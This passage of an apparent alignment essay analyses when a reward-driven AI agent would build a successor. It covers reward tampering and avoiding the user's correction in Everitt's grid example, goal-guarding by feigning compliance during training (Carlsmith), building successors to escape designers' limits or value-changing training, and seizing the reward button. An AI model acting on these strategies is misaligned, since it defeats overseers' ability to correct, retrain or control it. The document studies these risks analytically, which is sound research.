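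If the lock were good enough, the assumption that some way to control the reward exists would be false. Cohen thinks such a lock is achievable if the agent and the person who rewards it stay physically isolated together, and the agent cares only about reward it receives before the person leaves. Such an agent would gain nothing from a helper that started work after the person had left.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen dismisses the danger that an agent will edit a reward function it already knows. An agent that doesn't need to learn how the function works has no model of how its actions could change the function, so it won't try to. On this view, designers should worry more about the function's inputs. The essay also considers an agent that creates a helper to secure the agent's reward. As in the sorter's case, the helper is valuable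 because of what it does for its creator.

Cohen makes the related claim that two existing signal-seeking agents of similar ability would cooperate to secure both their rewards, because each could get what it wanted without much loss to the other. This gives one mind a reason to raise another's reward, but only as part of a bargain. A creator that can design its helper from scratch has less need to bargain.

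*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of future tampering would give a reward-maximizing agent a strong reason to preserve itself. A locked mind that expected its lock to fail eventually would want to be running when that happened, so it would be even less willing to let a successor replace it.

The most basic objection is that training with reward need not produce a mind that wants reward. Alex Turner argues this for a common family of training methods in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what raises the score in each one and then do it.

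The reply shows that a capable agent must be able to learn from reward, but not that it must want reward above everything else. A player can study the score to learn how a game works without wanting a score it got by cheating. Cohen's argument is much stronger if we assume that the agent wants the signal, as Ring and Orseau do by definition.

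## What does a mind that wants what its reward function rewards gain?

A content-seeking mind plans much like the realistic agents described earlier, so it gains nothing from a wireheaded successor. If the sorter wants sorted samples, we can treat its own totals from the earlier example as amounts of work, where one unit is a full day's samples sorted without a mistake. Building the successor then reduces the work from 60 units to 56, or to 2 if the sorter stops afterwards. The successor's reward doesn't count because it doesn't come from sorting.

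The signal-seeking sorter had the same three totals, since the lock makes its reward match its work. The two minds differ in how they value a successor that can sort. Suppose the creator spends ten days building a machine that sorts 90% of the samples correctly, then shuts down. A signal-seeking creator gets only the 2 units of reward it received while building. A content-seeking creator gets 2 + 90 × 0.9 = 83 units of sorted samples, because it values them whichever machine does the sorting.

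That holds only if the mind wants samples sorted, whoever sorts them. The sorter's reward function actually pays for samples that the sorter itself sorted, and a mind that cared about this detail would want to do the work in person. As Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives*, whether several copies of a system can achieve more than one copy depends on the precise wording of its goal. From here on, assume that the sorter simply wants samples sorted. (A reward function that paid for other minds' pleasure would change the answer, but that is a case for a later section.)

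### Why a chess machine keeps its goal

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the standard illustration, a chess machine with a register that records how many games it has won. If the machine's goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but doing so would achieve nothing if its goal were to win games.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent deciding whether to change its goal can only judge the change by its present goal. If a machine that seemed to want to win starts editing the register that holds its reward, then on this view we were wrong about what it wanted. It wanted a higher number in the register all along, and winning was just the best way it had found to raise it. This makes it true almost by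 definition that content-seeking minds, which want what their reward function rewards, don't wirehead, but it doesn't show how many minds are content-seeking.

Omohundro expects the chess machine to resist even a harmless-looking change of goal, such as being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some of them if he took it. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, an AI that can change its goals by editing its own source code may have no motive to do so.

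A lock on the reward function therefore removes only an option that a content-seeking mind would refuse anyway, and it may protect the mind from accidents. The mind would refuse that option for a successor too, just as Gandhi wouldn't give the pill to someone he was training to take over his work.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues make this argument precise in their work on reward tampering. They draw each situation as a *causal influence diagram*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

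In these diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. An arrow shows only that an effect is possible, so finding such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has anything to gain.

When something can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information from it. For example, a robot might clean its camera lens because it will act on what the camera shows.

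For an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent whose reward function can change, let A₁ be its first action, S₂ the state of the world afterwards, Θ₂ the settings of the reward function at that point, and R₂ the reward. Two chains lead from the action to the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent gets its reward by changing the world in the upper chain, as its designer intended, and by changing the reward function in the lower one. Everitt and colleagues argue in their Claim 5 that such an agent may therefore have a reason to tamper with its reward function.

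### Judging the future by today's function

Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in 2007, when he was designing "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any of their own code, including the reward function. His solution was to have the agent imagine possible futures and score them all with its current reward function, as the realistic and ignorant agents described earlier do. The agent's actions can't change that function, because it is in place before the agent acts. Scoring futures this way therefore breaks the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and makes the agent a content-seeking mind.

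A change to the function can still affect such an agent in a roundabout way. When the function changes, the agent starts acting on the new one, and it may undo its own earlier work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after a change of function, takes them out again to make room for diamonds. The chain is now longer:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

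Realistic agents take this chain into account when they plan, and ignorant ones don't.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how they differ. In the full version of the example, the reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. One tile holds a user, and if the agent steps on it, the user corrects both settings so that diamonds add to the reward and rocks subtract from it. The agent can also flip either setting itself, as before. For a grid with two rocks and one diamond, the table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished pushing them around.

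| Change to the settings | What the agent then brings in | Reward it receives | Score by its original function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| The agent sets diamonds to +1 | Two rocks and a diamond | 3 | 1 |
| The user corrects both settings | A diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary agent chooses actions based on the reward it will receive, so it changes the diamond setting and collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and takes later changes to that function into account, prefers to leave the settings alone. It also avoids the user, whose correction would turn it into an agent that brings in diamonds. Claim 6 is that such an agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

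An agent that ignores later changes expects to keep collecting rocks whatever happens to the settings, so it expects 2 in every row. According to Claim 7, it has no reason to influence its reward function, so it won't touch the settings or go out of its way to avoid the user. If the user is on its route, the user corrects it and it starts collecting diamonds.

A designer might well prefer the second agent, even though it plans on a false assumption. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that, among common learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA may naturally consider later changes to the function, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

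### What the creator wants from the successor's function

Everitt and colleagues model one agent whose function may change, rather than a creator and a separate machine, but the longer chain fits a successor well. For the sorter, it would be:

decision to build → successor's reward function → successor's actions → sorted samples

The creator cares about the successor's reward function because it determines what the successor does. How much reward the successor receives makes no difference to the creator.

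The successor's function can differ from the creator's and still preserve it. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues define preserving a function to mean that whatever is best under the new function is also best under the old one. A successor that received twice as much reward for every sample would meet this condition, because it would sort in exactly the same way. A wireheaded successor would not, because under its function leaving the samples unsorted is as good as sorting them.

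An unlocked successor can be acceptable to its creator if it is a content-seeking mind with a suitable reward function, since it will then leave that function alone. But the creator gains nothing from leaving out the lock, because at best the successor never uses its ability to change the function.

A content-seeking mind may want its successor to have a tighter lock than its own. The sorter's lock stops the sorter from changing its reward function, but its designers may still be able to change it. Suppose they plan to give the sorter a different task after day 50. If it does nothing, it gets 30 units of samples sorted. If it spends its first ten days building a copy that the designers can't reach, it can sort until day 50 and leave the rest to the copy, for a total of 2 + 40 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.6 = 56. The agent in the grid avoids the user for the same reason. Omohundro likewise expects systems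 to protect their goals by building copies or "proxy agents", and to spread them out so that losing one matters less.

### When others can see the reward function

Claims 6 and 7 assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. They also assume that the reward for a given state of the world doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has. Omohundro gives an odd example of a goal that violates the second assumption. A system whose utility is how long its stored utility function has the value zero would do best to overwrite that function.

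Claim 6 also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise an agent might change its function just to see how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues assume throughout that some working reward function always exists, so tampering can't break it.

The assumption that a mind's goals are private matters most for a successor, because other agents may treat a mind differently if they can tell what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent changes its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its old function as a result. They think this will usually happen only when the agent cares how others treat it and the others can see at least part of its function.

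Changing its goal can help an agent achieve its old one if someone else can check the goal itself. If only its behaviour mattered, the agent could change its behaviour and keep the goal. Miller and colleagues give the example of a gunman who has a brain scanner and threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its goal. The agent can't just pretend to change, because the scanner would reveal its real goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) contains a similar story, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps a machine that wants paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead.

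Promises can work the same way. In one of Miller and colleagues' games, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it no longer has any reason to reward her. Alice expects this, so she is mean, and the AI does worse than if she had trusted it. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would be nice and both would be better off.

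In another game, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing unless they agree. An agent that would find anything under $80 intolerable will probably get $80, as long as the other side knows this. But two such agents would both get nothing, because they couldn't agree on a split.

A locked mind can't change itself in these ways, but it could build a successor that already has the right goal for the bargain. The sorter could send a negotiator that hates any share below $80, and then spend the money on better equipment. So a content-seeking mind can have a reason to build a successor with a reward function different from its own.

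This seems to favour a locked successor over an unlocked one. The other side has to believe that the negotiator will keep its goal, and Miller and colleagues note that an agent gains less trust from changing its goal if it could easily change it again. The other side could also pressure an unlocked negotiator by offering it $30 and telling it to edit its reward function until it is happy with that. This demand would be pointless if the negotiator had a visible lock.

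An unlocked successor might do better if its creator couldn't foresee which bargains would come up, because it could make each new commitment when needed. But this is dangerous for the creator, as another of Miller and colleagues' stories shows. A machine that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives the two equal weight. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Both agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip machine has agreed to every change and ends up working against paperclips.

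Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine's first edit should have included a rule against any later edit that its original reward function would score as a loss. A creator could build the same rule into a successor. The successor could then make some edits, but it couldn't set its reward to the maximum whenever it liked.

Nobody could blackmail a wireheaded negotiator by threatening the sorted samples, but the negotiator would be useless because it would have no reason to hold out for good terms.

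How often this would matter depends on how much competition a mind faces. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, but think AIs in fierce competition might all end up with nearly the same goal. They argue from simple games and invented stories, and admit they don't know what kinds of negotiation an AI would expect to face.

### Can the creator trust what it builds?

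So far the sorter has been able to choose its successor's goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that it could. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that any AI considering building a more capable AI has the same problem humans have now. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that such a system shares its maker's goals, so the maker risks creating a powerful competitor instead of a helper. Salib concludes that runaway self-improvement is less likely than people commonly assume.

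Suppose the sorter builds the machine that should sort 90% of the samples and then shuts itself down, but there is a chance q that the machine wants something else and sorts nothing. As a rough estimate, the expected number of units sorted is 2 + 81 × (1 − q), or 83 − 81q. This is more than the 60 units from building nothing only if q is below about 28%. The sorter could stay switched on and go back to work if the machine turned out badly, but if Salib is right about powerful competitors, the machine might stop it.

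Omohundro argues that a system will usually want to preserve itself even when copies of it exist, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of the copies' commitment.

An AI has an advantage over human designers because it may be able to copy its own reward function into the successor. But even an exact copy might not be enough. Everitt and colleagues discuss reward functions that take the agent's beliefs about the world as their input. If the agent changes how it represents the world, the old function may reward the wrong things when applied to the new beliefs. An agent that foresees this will want to keep its way of representing the world or update the reward function to match. A more capable successor would probably represent the world differently from its creator, so the creator would have to translate the function correctly into the successor's representation.

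Doubts of this kind make an unlocked successor even less attractive. Suppose the sorter has given its successor the right function, but without a lock the successor has a 10% chance of wireheading on its first day. That risk reduces the expected amount of sorted work by 8.1 units. Each extra day of building reduces it by only 0.7, so it would be worth spending up to 11 more days on a reliable lock. The signal-seeking sorter would have spent at most five days on locking its helper. The content-seeking sorter has more to lose because it leaves all the sorting to its successor.

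A lock is much less useful against Salib's worry, because it also preserves any mistake in the function. If the sorter might have given its successor the wrong function, it would prefer a lock that stops the successor from editing the function but lets the sorter correct it. Human designers might want the same kind of lock on the sorter, for the same reason.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

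All of this assumes that a content-seeking mind has a reason to keep its goal. Many writers go further and claim that any rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, whatever they are, because it is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. Southan, Ward and Semler reject that claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025).

Southan and colleagues start from instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. This kind of rationality doesn't require them to have particular ends. Southan and colleagues argue that it doesn't require them to keep their ends either, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby neglect any goal it has.

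An unlocked sorter might want to sort samples on Monday, sort them, and then give up that goal that night. On Tuesday it would leave the samples alone, but it would no longer want them sorted, so it would not be failing to pursue a goal it still had.

The natural reply is that the sorter makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants Tuesday's samples sorted and can see that dropping the goal will leave them unsorted. In the comments on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Rhys Southan accepts that dropping a goal makes an agent worse at achieving it, but thinks this doesn't matter instrumentally because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails.

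The disagreement is about whether the sorter already cares on Monday about Tuesday's samples. If it does, it loses those samples by dropping its goal, whereas a sorter that wants only to do well by whatever goal it has at each moment loses nothing. One commenter on the post expects AIs to score every future state of the world by their current values, partly because humans roughly do, and such an AI would have a clear reason to keep those values. Southan finds that plausible but says the paper disputes a narrower claim, that instrumental rationality alone requires an agent to preserve its goals.

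This kind of preference is Schmidhuber's principle with today's values in place of today's reward function. A content-seeking mind has it by definition, so the timing problem doesn't affect Claim 6 or the earlier Theorem 16. It does threaten the broader claim about all rational agents, which may be too strong for other reasons as well. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds that such agents are biased towards preserving their desires but not guaranteed to do so.

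The timing problem also doesn't help a creator that keeps its own goal while it builds a different mind. The sorter wants sorted samples on each of the ten days it spends building a wireheaded successor, so getting 2 units done instead of 6 is an ordinary failure to pursue its goal.

If the sorter then shuts down, it loses another 54 units at a time when it no longer has any goals. Extending the timing argument to excuse that loss would also excuse a mind that switched itself off for no reason halfway through a job it wanted done, which is hard to accept. The extended argument would still not excuse the 4 units the sorter loses during the building.

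### Locks and limits on actions

A content-seeking mind may well object to a limit on what it can do, even though it doesn't object to a lock on its reward function. Suppose the sorter can sort only 60% of the samples because its designers switch off its robot arm at night. A successor with an arm that worked around the clock could sort 90%. If the sorter built this successor and shut down, the total would be 83 units, compared with 60 under the limit.

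Omohundro expects intelligent systems to treat such barriers as problems to solve. Designers might try to stop a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own machine code, or by giving it a revulsion at changing itself. Omohundro thinks it could respond by building proxy agents to run the computations it can't run itself. Penalties meant to keep an agent's influence small can have a similar gap, because a penalty tied to the agent's own power may not restrain a second machine that works on its behalf.

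In each of these cases, the creator wants a successor without the limit, but it doesn't need that successor to be unlocked. A successor with the sorter's reward function locked in place would serve the sorter perfectly well.

The two can be hard to separate in practice, though. If designers protect the reward function by sealing the mind's entire program, the mind also can't make its sorting code faster or more accurate. A content-seeking mind could then have a good reason to build a successor with an open program, since that would allow better sorting, but the successor would also be able to edit its reward function. Given enough time and skill, the creator would do what Lenat did with Eurisko and keep the reward function apart from the code that the successor could change.

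## What does a mind whose values were only shaped by reward gain?

A mind whose values were only shaped by reward need not value reward itself, so it need not gain anything from a successor's high reward. But its locked reward function may still be changing its values, and if so, it may want a successor whose values that function can't change.

### Reward as a cause of values

The best-known argument for expecting such minds is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the training methods Turner considers, an algorithm adjusts a neural network after each reward. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the thinking that came before it. He later corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so "chisels" habits of thought into the network. This can happen even if the network has never thought about reward.

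Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would train it to press the button more often, which it hasn't learned to want. It would also put away less rubbish, so a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

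Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce agents that care mainly about reward, though he thinks they may care about it a little. People are a mixed case even by his account, since he guesses that most would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

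Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care about that above everything else.

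There are also proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

How far the argument reaches is disputed. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner himself has since conceded that language models already know about reward when their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. (A later section covers the measurements.)

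### Minds that never stop learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* seek reward. Byrnes studies a hypothetical kind of AI that works like a brain and keeps learning for as long as it runs. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two learning processes in such a mind. One improves its picture of the world, and the other adjusts its desires after each reward. Over time, the second process makes the desires match the reward function more closely, including the function's mistakes. If the mind ever tried wireheading, this process would make it want to keep doing so.

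However, reward can adjust a desire only after the mind has acted, so the mind judges a plan by the desires it already has. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but these people decide based on their learned values. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding.

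Byrnes adds that for some plans, such as releasing a copy of oneself, the correction comes too late. Building a successor and then shutting down is one such plan. The creator decides by its present values and is no longer running when any later reward could change its mind.

A reader asked Byrnes about a mathematician who is offered a drug that would make him feel he had proved a famous theorem. The reader thought the mathematician would probably refuse, which is puzzling if reward formed his values. Byrnes thinks it depends on the drug. The brain rewards satisfying curiosity and winning admiration, rather than proofs as such. The mathematician might happily take a pill he expected to bring him both, since he would assume he was going to solve some other important problem. He would refuse a false memory of the proof. He would also refuse a pill that only produced the good feeling, for the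 same reason many people refuse cocaine.

The reader wasn't convinced, and suggested that evolution had given people their attachment to real results, whereas an artificial agent that learned only from its own reward might start to pursue the reward instead of the theorem as soon as it became a little smarter. Byrnes replied that understanding how an addictive drug works doesn't make anyone addicted to it. That seems right for a mind that already has other values, but those values might not form before the mind first tries the drug.

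If the mathematician doesn't want the feeling for himself, he has no obvious reason to build a machine that has it, though he might well want one that proves theorems. Byrnes makes a similar point about self-deception in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. He wouldn't be any happier with a successor that believed it.

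### What constant reward does to a successor that still learns

In the earlier sections, the wireheaded successor sorted no samples because it received 1 whether it sorted or not. That assumes the successor chooses its actions for their reward. A reward-shaped successor could start out acting on its creator's values, even with its reward fixed at 1. Its later behavior depends on how it learns.

Suppose the successor either sorts or idles each day, and let p be the chance that it sorts. Its network stores this chance as a number θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a higher θ means more sorting. A simple learning rule called REINFORCE changes θ at the end of each day:

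- If the successor sorted, θ rises by α·r·(1 − p).
- If it idled, θ falls by α·r·p.

Here r is the day's reward and α sets the step size. With r = 1, α = 1 and p = 0.6, a day of sorting raises θ by 0.4, which takes p to about 0.69. A day of idling lowers θ by 0.6, which takes p to about 0.45. The average change in θ is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

So constant reward strengthens whatever the successor happened to do that day, without pushing it in any particular direction. A few idle days early on can grow into a habit. Over a long run, the successor will tend to drift towards either sorting or idling nearly all the time, and which one is largely a matter of luck.

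Many learning rules replace the reward r in the formulas with r − b, where b is the reward the learner expected. Suppose b starts at 0.6 and moves halfway towards the latest reward each day. The successor's reward of 1 then exceeds its expectation by 0.4 on the first day, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third. By the seventh day the difference is below 0.01, and the successor learns almost nothing more from the reward. Over 90 days the differences add up to only 0.8, compared with 90 units of reward under the simpler rule.

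A creator could therefore give its own values to a successor whose values were only shaped by reward, and expect constant reward to leave those values mostly unchanged. The successor would be wireheaded but would still do its work. The level of the reward wouldn't matter to the creator, because a reward fixed at 0.3 would also stop shaping the successor's values once the successor expected it.

The drawback is that the successor could no longer learn from reward when it made a mistake. Byrnes thinks pausing this kind of learning might make an AI somewhat less capable, but less so if it relies on planning rather than habit. The AI would still be learning how the world works.

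### Escaping the reward function

Suppose that early in training, the sorter's most careful work also tended to be its most accurate, so reward left it caring about samples being sorted without damage. Its locked reward function counts only correct sorting. Further training will make it faster and rougher, and it will gradually stop caring about damage. By its present values, its work is worth 0.6 a day for the next 10 days and 0.3 a day for the 90 days after that.

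As before, the sorter takes 10 days to build a successor, manages only 0.2 a day during that time, and then shuts down. The table is based on the assumption that a copy in the same training would also keep its values for 10 days before they changed.

| What the sorter does | Calculation | Total by its present values |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in training | 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.3 | 33 |
| Hands over to a copy in the same training | 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3 | 32 |
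| Hands over to a successor whose values are fixed | 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.6 | 56 |

The sorter gains 23 units by handing over to a successor with fixed values. This figure doesn't count the successor's reward, and the sorter might even have received more reward by staying in training. Unlike the content-seeking sorter, which wanted to protect its reward function from its designers, this one wants to protect its values from the reward function.

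The motive to build disappears if training does little damage. If training left the sorter's values unchanged, it would get 60 by staying and 56 by building. Building is worthwhile only if training would cut the later daily figure below about 0.56. The sorter must also care about the distant future. If it discounts each day by a factor of 0.9 and both options run on indefinitely, staying is worth about 5.0 and building about 3.4.

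In a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that an AI that wanted to stop its desires from changing could build a successor, perhaps starting from a copy of itself, with different code for updating desires. It could also turn down its own learning rate, or build a button for inspecting and reversing each change before it takes effect.

The sorter would give up less by using those other methods than by building a successor. If it could switch off its own learning without giving anything up, it would keep its values and get the full 60. It might also protect them by never trying rough handling, so that reward could not reinforce it. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason. Building a successor becomes attractive when the lock covers the learning process as well as the reward function, and the sorter can't avoid the experiences that would change its values.

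The sorter gains nothing from an unlocked successor if it can build one whose values no longer respond to reward. But a successor may have to keep learning from reward to do its job well. An unlocked successor could then rewrite its reward function to reward careful handling, so that further learning supported its values instead of weakening them. This gives the sorter a reason to leave out the lock. Such a rewrite would be the opposite of wireheading, because the new function would still have to distinguish good work from bad.

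In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope writes that the rubbish-collecting AI would probably want control of the reward button after all, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this seeking power rather than seeking reward, though the two could look much the same to an observer.

The wish to keep one's present desires made Gandhi refuse the pill and would lead realistic agents to stop their own learning. Byrnes considers this wish a very strong default, but not an inevitable one. People often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and feel they have become wiser, though a cynic might call this a rationalization, since they had no choice. Still, a sorter that valued learning from experience might likewise accept its new indifference to damage, and then it would have no reason to build the successor.

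### Would the values survive?

The calculation assumes that the sorter's values would reach the successor intact. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises doubts relevant to this assumption in discussing a strategy called *goal-guarding*. An AI that cares about what happens after its training might earn high reward during training, hoping that this will keep training from changing its goals.

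Goal-guarding would be an alternative to building a successor. The sorter could handle samples roughly during training, secretly keep its concern for them, and return to careful work afterwards. If training lasted 50 days, it would get 50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.6 = 45, which is better than 33 but worse than the 56 from building a successor. Goal-guarding would beat building only if training ended within about 13 days.

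Carlsmith doubts that an AI's goals would stop changing altogether once it plays along with training. Some researchers expect them to, because the AI would already be aiming at exactly what training rewards. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain, strengthening whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse. Carlsmith suspects the altruist would come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at badly stacked bricks. Values aren't neatly separate from the habits and patterns of attention that make someone good at a job, so it is hard to change one without the other.

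This makes goal-guarding less reliable, which is a reason to leave training by building a successor. But it also complicates building the successor. An exact copy of the sorter with its learning switched off would start with the right values but sort no better than the sorter does now. To make a more capable successor, the sorter would probably have to train it, and the training could change its values along with its skills.

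Constant reward wouldn't fully solve this problem. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that if many different goals would lead an AI to play along with training equally well, its performance no longer depends on which of them it has. Training could then turn an AI that wants paperclips into one that wants staples without reducing its reward. With reward fixed at 1, none of the successor's values would affect its reward. Any other part of training that kept changing the network, such as a penalty on large parameters, could then gradually erase those values, so switching off learning would be safer.

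Even values that don't change can go wrong when a mind's picture of the world changes, just as a copied reward function can. Byrnes expects this with any value that rests on a fuzzy concept. The sorter's successor might meet a new kind of sample for which "damage" has no clear meaning and, with no further reward to guide it, extend the concept in a way the sorter would have hated. The sorter can tolerate a good deal of this, because handing over still beats staying as long as the successor's work averages more than about 0.34 a day by the sorter's present values.

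The sorter could still value the work of an heir whose values had changed slightly. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and expects its successor to want blue ones. The successor would have to spend some resources on paint, but blue paperclips are still paperclips, so the first AI would much rather give power to this successor than to most others. If the sorter counts its heir's work at a fraction c of its full value, handing over is worth 2 + 54c, which is more than 33 when c is above about 57%.

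Carlsmith also notes, as a reason for pessimism, that small differences between goals may lead to very different outcomes when a powerful mind pursues them to the extreme. A slightly altered successor might be nearly as good as the original in a laboratory but almost worthless if it reshaped the world. But an agent that refused to empower any version of itself with slightly different goals would achieve little if its goals kept changing. Carlsmith finds this argument for tolerance fairly plausible for goals that training directly rewards, but is less sure about goals that concern what happens after training.

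The sorter also has to compare its successor with what it will become itself if it stays. In the desert, Carlsmith might keep stacking bricks even though he expected it to change him, because a failed escape could lead the machine to change him more. The sorter's attempt could fail too, for example if its designers noticed the successor and switched off both it and the sorter. If q is the chance that this happens on the day of the handover, building is worth 2 + 54 × (1 − q), which exceeds 33 only if q is below about 43%.

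As Carlsmith observes, none of this requires the sorter to think of the successor as itself, unless the sorter's goal refers to the sorter. The successor could serve such a goal only if it somehow counted as the same mind as the sorter.

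## Can a successor's reward be the creator's own?

Unlike the goal "samples get sorted", the goal "I get a high reward" changes meaning depending on which mind has it, because "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. Philosophers call words like "I", "here", "now" and "this" *indexical*.

An indexical goal, such as "maximize my reward", can seem fully specified until somebody builds a copy. While the sorter is the only machine of its kind, every reading of "my" gives the same number. Once a successor exists, different readings give different numbers, and the sorter's past may not determine which one it wanted to maximize.

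### What "my" could refer to

"My reward" could mean whatever arrives through this reward channel, as it does in Ring and Orseau's formula. A sorter with that goal would value the channel's reward equally whichever program received it. It would give up its place to a machine that sorts 90% of the samples correctly, because the channel would then carry 2 + 90 × 0.9 = 83 units instead of 60. It would still place no value on a wireheaded successor's reward, because that reward arrives through a different channel.

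*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) instead defines the self by information. An agent's "locus of the self" is roughly everything that feeds into its reward calculation, so if all of that comes from another agent, the locus is that other agent. The sorter's reward depends on how many samples it sorts correctly, so the successor is not part of its self in this sense. It would be if the designers had based the sorter's reward on the successor's.

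A narrower reading limits "my" to the process now running. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses a human counterpart, Thomas Nagel's "day-person", who exists only as long as a stream of consciousness continues unbroken and so dies on falling asleep. Parfit accepts that the concept applies to something real but thinks it draws boundaries in unimportant places. A sorter that drew the same boundaries would have no interest in reward after its next restart, let alone in a successor's reward.

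"My" could also cover every copy of the same program. *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025), a paper on quantum mechanics, ties an agent's identity to its policy, so two duplicates are one agent as long as they share a policy. A sorter that sees itself this way has a reason to build ordinary locked copies. If one copy worked beside it from day 11, the pair would collect 2 + 90 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 110 units.

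Whether a wireheaded successor can be such a copy depends on where its reward function is. If the function is part of the program, changing it makes a different program. But in Sutton and Barto's framework the reward function is outside the learner, so the sorter could run an exact duplicate of its own program and connect it to a source that always gives a reward of 1. The two would turn experience into action by the same rule and differ only in what they experienced. Their combined reward would be 56 + 90 = 146.

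When a designer writes the goal as a formula, the formula settles what "my" refers to. A mind that picked up the goal in training might have no settled answer. (A later section covers how widely trained models draw the line.)

On the remaining reading, "my" refers to whatever continues this mind. The sorter then faces the old philosophical problem of what makes someone the same person over time.

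### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by machine. A Scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. A Replicator on Mars then builds an exact copy out of new matter, and the copy wakes up seeming to remember pressing the button that started the scan. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and someone exactly like him takes his place.

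In the *branch-line case*, a new Scanner makes the recording without destroying the original man, but it damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within a few days. Over an intercom he talks to his Replica on Mars, who has another forty years to live and promises to look after his family and finish his book. If the man on Earth pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing, so they seem to be two people. Parfit doesn't dispute that, but he thinks the dying man's situation is not nearly as bad as ordinary death.

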